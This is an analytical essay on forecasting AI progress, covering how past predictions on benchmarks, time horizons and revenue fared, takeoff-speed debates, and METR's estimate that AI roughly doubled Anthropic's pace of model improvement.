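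This arithmetic scores the two probabilities, but it is less clear how well it tests the theories behind them. Christiano wrote in advance that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extend, and companies had invested little in machine theorem proving, so a surprise there would be little evidence against smooth progress in crowded fields. He still expected a gold medal to raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very fast transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%.

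The result also depended partly on luck. Gold requires a threshold score, and Google had scored 28 points the year before, so solving one more problem was enough. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems of medium difficulty or below. If the fifth problem had been harder, both systems might have won silver, and Christiano's forecast would have looked better even though the systems were just as capable.

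In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's Olympiad team, was Steinhardt's doctoral student. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast several measures for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually open to fast progress. The table combines the median forecasts and results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column shows the share of respondents whose 80% interval contained the result.

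| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
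| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% may refer to the lower figure. On average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, which is very good calibration. Revenue was much harder to forecast: many respondents assumed it would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew nearly fivefold from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

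The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. The median of the earlier answers was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median of the later ones was about 10% above it. On Cybench, some respondents paid little attention to the existing trend and argued that the tasks were hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores.

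### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project, LEAP, that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared his own and others' forecasts with what had happened by October.

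Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The record had already passed 32% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. His forecasts imply that the log-odds of the best score would rise by about 1.1 a year between 2026 and 2030, but they rose by 3.2 in the nine months to September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but the best system had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Panelists disagreed widely about this test. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on its hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

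The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. To rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, the record would have had to double about every seven months, METR's original estimate of the pace since 2019. Todd forecast 6 hours (with a range of about 5 to 9), which would require a doubling about every four months. In October he considered that forecast on track.

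The forecasts missed by the most on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Their median answer was about 2054, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 28 years earlier. If the median researcher thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas.

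Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The outcomes of three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the two forecasts that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. His forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

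### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra began with the trend since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 hours because the pace might have increased. The table shows how fast the horizon would have to double, starting from five hours in late November 2025, to reach each part of her forecast.

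| Part of the forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.3 months |
| Median | 24 hours | 5.8 months |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.4 months |

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. From there, the horizon would have to double once in nearly eleven months to reach her median of 24 hours. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 was hardly better than its predecessor, and the horizon would have to double about every five months to reach 24 hours. If it was 66 hours, Opus 4.6 had already passed her 80th percentile. The estimate alone therefore didn't show that her forecast was too low.

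Cotra concluded that her forecast was too low, partly from the results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. She now guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours to 100 by then would take one doubling every 3.5 months, close to the 3.6 months that METR estimated in November. At METR's pace, even a horizon of 5.3 hours in February would grow to about 42 hours by the end of the year, just above her 80th percentile. Her median was almost certainly too low, but she had given about a 20% chance to results that high, so she was not badly overconfident.

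### Forecasts that were too fast

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made errors in both directions. Early in 2025 he thought very fast progress was plausible that year, but GPT-5's time horizon in August fell well short of it. He then lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and forecast that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. METR later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The much faster progress he had considered plausible came later than he had thought it might, after he had become less confident in it.

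*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By October, Todd put the figure at 70 to 90%. At 65%, events that the scenario placed a year ahead take about 18 months, and at 70 to 90% they take 13 to 17 months. The early gap arose partly because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, before a METR study found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. But they underestimated revenue. The scenario's leading company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. The scenario described the single course of events the forecasters thought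 most likely, and their median dates were later, so a somewhat slower outcome is only weak evidence against them.

Company leaders gave even earlier dates. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, still considered this on track that August, according to *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*. AI has since solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, but the forecast covered most disciplines, and its deadline has not quite passed.

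A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away, and still gave the same estimate 20 months later. The reader also noted that Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts held up fairly well if events they expected in six months were allowed six to 18 months, but Musk's forecasts would have been wrong even with that adjustment.

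### Mistakes that recur

Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, because he could not tell which would continue. Cotra made a smaller adjustment in the same direction, from just under 20 hours to 24. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, and 3.6 months gives about 64. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 34 hours, which is wrong by a factor of nearly two whichever trend holds. It can still be a sensible median if both trends seem equally likely, but the interval should then include both 18 and 64. Cotra's 20th to 80th percentile range, 15 to 40 hours, included 18 but not 64.

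Another mistake was to read bounded scores on a linear scale, which Todd says he had stopped doing by the end of 2025. This explains part of the miss in Steinhardt's contest. In the first year, MATH scores rose 7.5 times as much as the entrants expected in percentage points and 3.9 times as much in log-odds, so the forecasts were badly wrong even on the better scale.

Forecasters were also slow to believe that the pace of progress had changed. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how pessimism spread in October 2025, when the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he called them a powerful alien tool. Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its faster pace. False alarms are common, so it is often reasonable to doubt a change of pace. But by late 2025 the faster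 pace had lasted more than a year, and the public mood was a poor reason to expect it to end. The people who forecast FrontierMath just after o3 made the opposite mistake by giving too much weight to one dramatic result.

### Whether the remembered forecasts are a fair sample

People retell a forecast that was wrong by 28 years more often than one that was nearly right. Complete records avoid this problem because they include the failures. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them all the next. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its writers choose the questions and do the grading, so the 48% success rate may overstate their accuracy.

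Reviewing forecasts before their target dates creates a subtler bias. If AI solves a famous problem in 2026, a forecast of 2054 is shown to be too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2054 has passed. Suppose that 100 forecasters each predict a different milestone for 2035, and that half of the milestones arrive early and half late. A reviewer in 2026 would find some that had arrived early and none that had arrived late, and might conclude that forecasters always underestimate progress. Todd's review has the same problem, because a record can pass a year-end forecast in April, while a forecast that was too high remains undecided until December. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from an essay that extended trends to forecast AGI by 2027, and finds four still undecided, three on track and one wrong.

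The fairest test uses questions with a fixed date that has passed. On the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the median forecast was nearly exact twice, too low twice and too high once. These results show a much weaker tendency to underestimate progress than the famous misses suggest, although the respondents were more optimistic than most experts. The questions in Steinhardt's contest and the tournament were also fixed in advance, and the AI forecasts there were mostly too low, so the selection of famous misses cannot explain the whole pattern.

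The misses are also not independent. Many of those from 2025 and 2026 came from the faster pace of progress that began around the arrival of reasoning models, and the 2022 errors on MATH and MMLU came from an earlier improvement in language models. Ten forecasts that missed the same change provide little more evidence about the next change than one forecast does. A forecaster who now uses the faster trend has already corrected for the latest change, so adjusting further for past underestimates would amount to predicting another change.

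## When the causes of progress change

A forecaster who predicts another change of pace needs a reason to think that the causes of progress are changing. Extrapolating a fitted trend can't provide that reason, because it is only valid if money, computing power and researchers keep growing and combining as they did before. The trend in Go held while small teams wrote the programs, and failed when a large company began using a new method. AI research may now be going through a deeper change, because AI systems do a growing share of it. Forecasters have argued since at least 2008 about how to treat such a case.

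### The dispute over the outside view

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, argues that because jumps are rare, we need a strong reason to expect one from AI. It examined eleven arguments that AGI is unusually likely to bring a jump and found none of them convincing, though it considers the question open.

Several of these arguments would apply equally well to older technologies. One is that a company that has built one AGI could soon run a huge number of copies, suddenly increasing the world's supply of intelligence. But all software is easy to copy, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already running on just as many machines. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, so that whoever finds it gets most of the gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare.

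A third argument is that a small improvement can cross an important threshold, as when a slightly better boat is the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to build it, so bullet speed might jump while buyers' value for money hardly changes.

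Robin Hanson agrees that a single project is unlikely to leap ahead, but he takes very fast growth seriously. *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) divides human history into periods of roughly steady growth. Humanity took about 200,000 years or more to double as hunter-gatherers and about 900 years as farmers, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Both transitions raised the growth rate at least 60-fold, and another increase of that size would cut the doubling time to three months or less. Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up together, because firms trade with each other and copy each other's improvements.

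In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson also offered a precedent for self-improvement. In the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The team produced the mouse and early hypertext, but it never outpaced the rest of the industry.

Paul Christiano expects progress to be continuous but to become extremely fast. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster world growth than any in living memory. His main argument is that, because developers compete, someone will be able to build a slightly worse AI before anyone can build one that transforms the economy. People will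 already be using the worse one to make money and speed up research. A system could be far ahead of all others only if everyone had overlooked valuable intermediate steps.

Yudkowsky objects to using past technological progress as the reference class. Past cases are a good guide when the new case has the same causes, as when a student estimates how long an essay will take from how long earlier ones took. Every record of technological progress comes from a world in which the research was done by human brains, which stayed about the same while their tools improved. If AI systems do the research, each advance also improves the researcher. Yudkowsky concludes that the old records come from a different process.

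One of his oldest illustrations uses computer chips. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of chips, and the engineers are themselves programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the engineers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The whole series of doublings fits within four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …), whereas the old rate would have produced only two doublings in that time.

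This result holds only if thinking is the only thing that takes time. If half of every two-year cycle is spent building factories, and faster engineers can't shorten that half, the doublings take 2 years, then 1.5, then 1.25, and never less than 1, so the feedback loop can at most double the pace. The disagreement is therefore partly about measurable quantities, above all how much of the work speeds up when the researchers do.

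Yudkowsky's other main evidence is evolution. Humans are closely related to chimpanzees and have larger brains, but only humans went to the Moon, so he argues that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects. Christiano and AI Impacts reply that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies work directly on the abilities they want. AI Impacts adds that language, which let people share innovations, may explain more of humanity's success than individual intelligence does.

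AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else. It would take the argument that self-improvement will cause a sudden jump more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if quantitative models of the loop implied very rapid growth.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the phrase "outside view" was confusing the debate because people used it for many different methods. These included counting outcomes in a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several models, correcting for a known bias, deferring to other people and distrusting a conclusion because it sounds strange. He argued that forecasting research supports the use of reference classes, but people treat that research as support for other methods with much weaker evidence behind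 them. He recommended naming the method instead. That would help here, since AI Impacts and Hanson both take an outside view but count different things. AI Impacts counts jumps in individual technologies and finds few, while Hanson counts changes in the growth rate of the world economy and finds precedents for an enormous one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its evaluators spent just over eleven weeks there, from mid-August to late October, doing the equivalent of two to three full-time staff's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for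 the work.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A year at the new pace brings 1.9 years of progress at the earlier pace, which is 0.9 years early by the years-early formula. AI Impacts' method counts only jumps of at least ten years, so it would not count this as a jump, however much it mattered.

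The interval leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of analysis. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

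A forecaster also has to ask whether the new data show a change of pace or a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models that METR included don't fit that pattern. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI to redraw the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well. If that is right, the lasting change is smaller than METR's headline figure.

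Outsiders can't settle such questions because they have seen so little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Releasing it might not have settled these questions either, since METR considered much of it open to several interpretations.

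Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and Bot Mutiny's summary lists some reasons for caution. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

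Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared two versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

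### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI had so far sped up progress by helping people work faster. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported early signs that this might change.

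For AI to double the overall pace, it would have to speed up those people far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

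0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

If algorithms accounted for two thirds of the old pace of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each, so improving algorithms three times as fast with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra allowed for uncertainty and estimated the required speed-up of researchers at four to nine times. She then raised the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

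Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. METR's earlier study found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, made a more cautious estimate from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some colleagues disagreed, and the estimate depends on each line of code being worth as much as before.

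The gap between these estimates affects how much of the speed-up METR measured can be explained by faster researchers. In the simple model above, researchers who work 12 times as fast would raise the overall pace by a factor of 2.2, more than enough to explain METR's measurement, but researchers who work only twice as fast would raise it by a factor of 1.2, leaving most of the speed-up to other causes.

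Anthropic's progress sped up about twofold in late 2025, possibly because it adopted an existing method late. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress had sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's had not. If both companies gained from the same training method at different times, the later speed-up can be explained without AI doing research. Epoch AI dates the change in the overall frontier to April 2024, when the pace rose by 90%, and nobody had suggested that AI research assistants caused that change. This explanation is partly compatible with METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, but METR thought AI had since become the main cause.

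Another possibility is that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for the tests. Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

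software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do because there is no full public record of its spending. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI might have caused the extra spending by making experiments more worthwhile. But the pace would then depend on how long the company can keep buying computing power, so AI could not keep accelerating research by itself.

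### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project had published its latest forecasts less than three months before METR's report. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (1 plus roughly 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9). Even the group's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. It also put progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

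The group then made its forecasts earlier. It focuses on a milestone it calls the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given the earliest forecast, with even odds of reaching the milestone before 2029. Now all the contributors expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

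They reached this conclusion by several routes, which gave these dates:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of the AIs' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

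The listed methods are less independent than they seem, because they all draw on recent evidence about AI speeding up research, much of it from Anthropic. The earliest date depends on treating METR's estimate as correct. When the group also required its model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because the remaining model runs grew more slowly.

A forecaster who had given such a speed-up a 4% chance should allow for an error in the measurement. Suppose, with invented figures, that METR would report a speed-up this large 70% of the time if it were real, and 15% of the time if it were not. The probability that it is real is then

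0.04 × 0.7 / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 16%

If METR would make such a mistake only 2% of the time, the probability rises to 59%. So a forecaster's confidence depends heavily on how much the hidden evidence reduces the chance of error, which people outside METR and Anthropic can't judge well. A 4% prior may also have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz thought the companies' own statements had already made a larger figure likely.

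Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, drew a more limited conclusion. He thought the report strongly supported the claim that AI will soon do all AI research. He distinguished this from a claim people often confuse with it, that progress will then keep accelerating even without more computing power (an intelligence explosion). He thought the evidence for this second claim was moderate and left the question open.

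Davidson divided the feedback loop into three links. The first, from better models to more research labour, now looked much stronger to him because about two years' worth of progress on the index had produced far more labour than he expected. The second is from more labour to more useful research when the computing power for experiments stays fixed. He changed his mind only slightly about this link, because METR's finding counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps, but computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. The third, from research effort to better models, looked a bit stronger than before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gave more weight to METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, and METR was not confident in this finding.

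### Naam's objection from real work

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued that the loop was too weak to sustain itself and estimated that it would have to be five to ten times as strong. In the simplest model of such a loop, each improvement produces another r times as large, so the total improvement is 1 / (1 − r) times the original. The process runs away only if r reaches 1. If r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, feedback adds 11% to 25% to any initial gain. Naam also wrote that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens this part of his case, though a doubling of the pace is still far from a runaway process.

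Naam later objected that benchmark time horizons far exceed those for the messier work inside companies. He converted the best capabilities-index score of September 1 into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The earlier ratios of 33 and 41 are smaller because they compare the same models on both measures. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the matching ratios were 111 and 114.

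Critics replied that the capabilities index might be the wrong basis for estimating time horizons. This is plausible because the conversion from index scores to time horizons was fitted to models with much shorter horizons. They also replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had not published comparable figures, so Naam used little or no data from it, and nobody outside the company can check whether it is far ahead.

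The third reply was that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even a few such tasks can shorten an 80% horizon a lot. Suppose that a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, and that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible for anyone. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth. Its 50% horizon falls by only about a third. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, though a 15% share would not fully explain a factor of 33.

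None of the three replies directly explains why the gap grew between June and October. If the ratio were constant, benchmarks would overstate what AI can do at work but still correctly measure how fast it is improving. A growing ratio means that AI is also improving more slowly on real work, which the feedback loop depends on, than on benchmarks. But AI can speed up research without long horizons, since one person can give it hundreds of 12-minute jobs. METR's finding that AI helped a great deal but fell short of major independent contributions is consistent with short horizons on real work.

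### A mixed forecast

Forecasters who can't tell whether the causes of progress will last can make a forecast for each possibility and weight the forecasts by probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the best 50% time horizon on benchmark tasks is now 16 hours. The table shows three possible doubling times. METR first measured a doubling time of 7 months and more recently one of 3.6 months. A doubling time of 1.8 months would require the pace to double again.

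| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time until the horizon reaches 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 42 months |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | 21 months |
| 1.8 months | about 1,600 hours | 11 months |

Each pace depends on different assumptions about what causes progress. *METR Time Horizons* explains why progress might slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been raising the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. If that share starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% in two years, after which the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power. The 3.6-month pace would continue if other gains, including help from AI, replaced that source of growth. The 1.8-month pace requires AI to speed up research considerably more than it does now.

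Recent time horizons already include the results of faster research, so halving the 3.6-month doubling time because METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled would count the same acceleration twice. METR's assessment is evidence about what caused the acceleration, and so about whether the pace is likely to rise again.

Suppose a forecaster gave the 7-month, 3.6-month and 1.8-month paces weights of 30%, 60% and 10% before reading the assessment. The forecaster then estimates how likely METR would be to publish such findings if each pace held for the coming year. Someone who trusts METR's account of the causes might estimate 20%, 40% and 80%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.08, which sum to 0.38. Dividing each product by that total gives new weights of 16%, 63% and 21%. Someone who finds nostalgebraist's or Tadepalli's explanation more plausible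 might instead estimate 30%, 40% and 50%, because the findings would then be weaker evidence about the future.

| Reading of the evidence | Weight on 7 months | Weight on 3.6 months | Weight on 1.8 months | Average horizon | Average on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assessment | 30% | 60% | 10% | 280 hours | 150 hours |
| Sceptical about the causes | 24% | 63% | 13% | 330 hours | 170 hours |
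| Trusting METR's account | 16% | 63% | 21% | 450 hours | 220 hours |

The median is 161 hours in every row because the 3.6-month pace always has more than half the weight. The mean changes a lot. In the last row, the 1.8-month pace has 21% of the weight but accounts for about three quarters of the mean. Someone planning for a machine that becomes dangerous at 1,000 hours needs to know the chance of reaching that level within a year, rather than the median or the mean. That chance rises from 10% in the first row to 21% in the last.

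Given Naam's evidence, a benchmark horizon needs a separate correction to turn it into a horizon for real work, but this correction doesn't change the weights. However, if horizons on real research are growing slowly, AI is also less likely to speed up research much further, which is a reason to move some weight away from the 1.8-month pace.

A constant doubling time also describes a feedback loop poorly. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After one year the horizon is about 230 hours, not far above the 161 hours expected at a constant pace. After two years it is about 22,000 hours, compared with 1,600 at a constant pace. A forecast that assumes a constant doubling time can therefore be nearly right after one year but far too low after two.

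New horizon measurements will take time to show which pace is correct. After four months, the three paces give horizons of 24, 35 and 75 hours, and an interval proportionally as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 could easily contain all three. Evidence from other companies may help sooner. If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI and Google should also speed up as their own researchers come to rely on it. For OpenAI, this would be a second speed-up. If Anthropic was only late to benefit from reinforcement learning, OpenAI has already had its speed-up and should continue at its present pace.

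## What an unbroken trend says about the ceiling

If any of the three doubling times in that mixed forecast stayed constant for long enough, time horizons would pass any level. Real growth stops somewhere, but METR's November 2026 update, with its doubling time of 3.6 months, showed no sign of this happening yet. That is less informative than it sounds, partly because growth can look steady until it is fairly close to a ceiling, and partly because people use words like "limit" and "wall" for several different things.

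### Four kinds of limit

A chart can flatten because systems have reached the top of a test's scale, in which case the remedy is a harder test. In January, METR noted that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and said it was working on "raising the ceiling" of its measurements.

Progress can also stop because developers run short of inputs, such as money, chips, electricity or training data, even though the approach would still improve with more of them.

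An approach's ceiling is the best it can do with unlimited inputs, so getting past it takes a different approach. The scaling laws for language models include such a limit, the part of the prediction loss that no amount of computing power removes.

Finally, an approach may work only for some kinds of task. AlphaGo became better at Go than any person but could do nothing else. The approach behind today's models may not work for tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Models did poorly on such tasks in METR's November tests, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data. These results describe the models of late 2026 and don't show that the approach can never do such work.

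A rising chart is evidence that none of the first three limits has taken effect on the tasks it covers. It gives almost no evidence about the fourth, because a chart of one kind of task doesn't show how models do on another.

### How near a ceiling can be without showing

The usual model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the relative growth rate is

r(1 − y/K)

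Here y is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 1% below r, too small a difference to notice. It is 20% below r at 20% of the ceiling and 50% below at half the ceiling.

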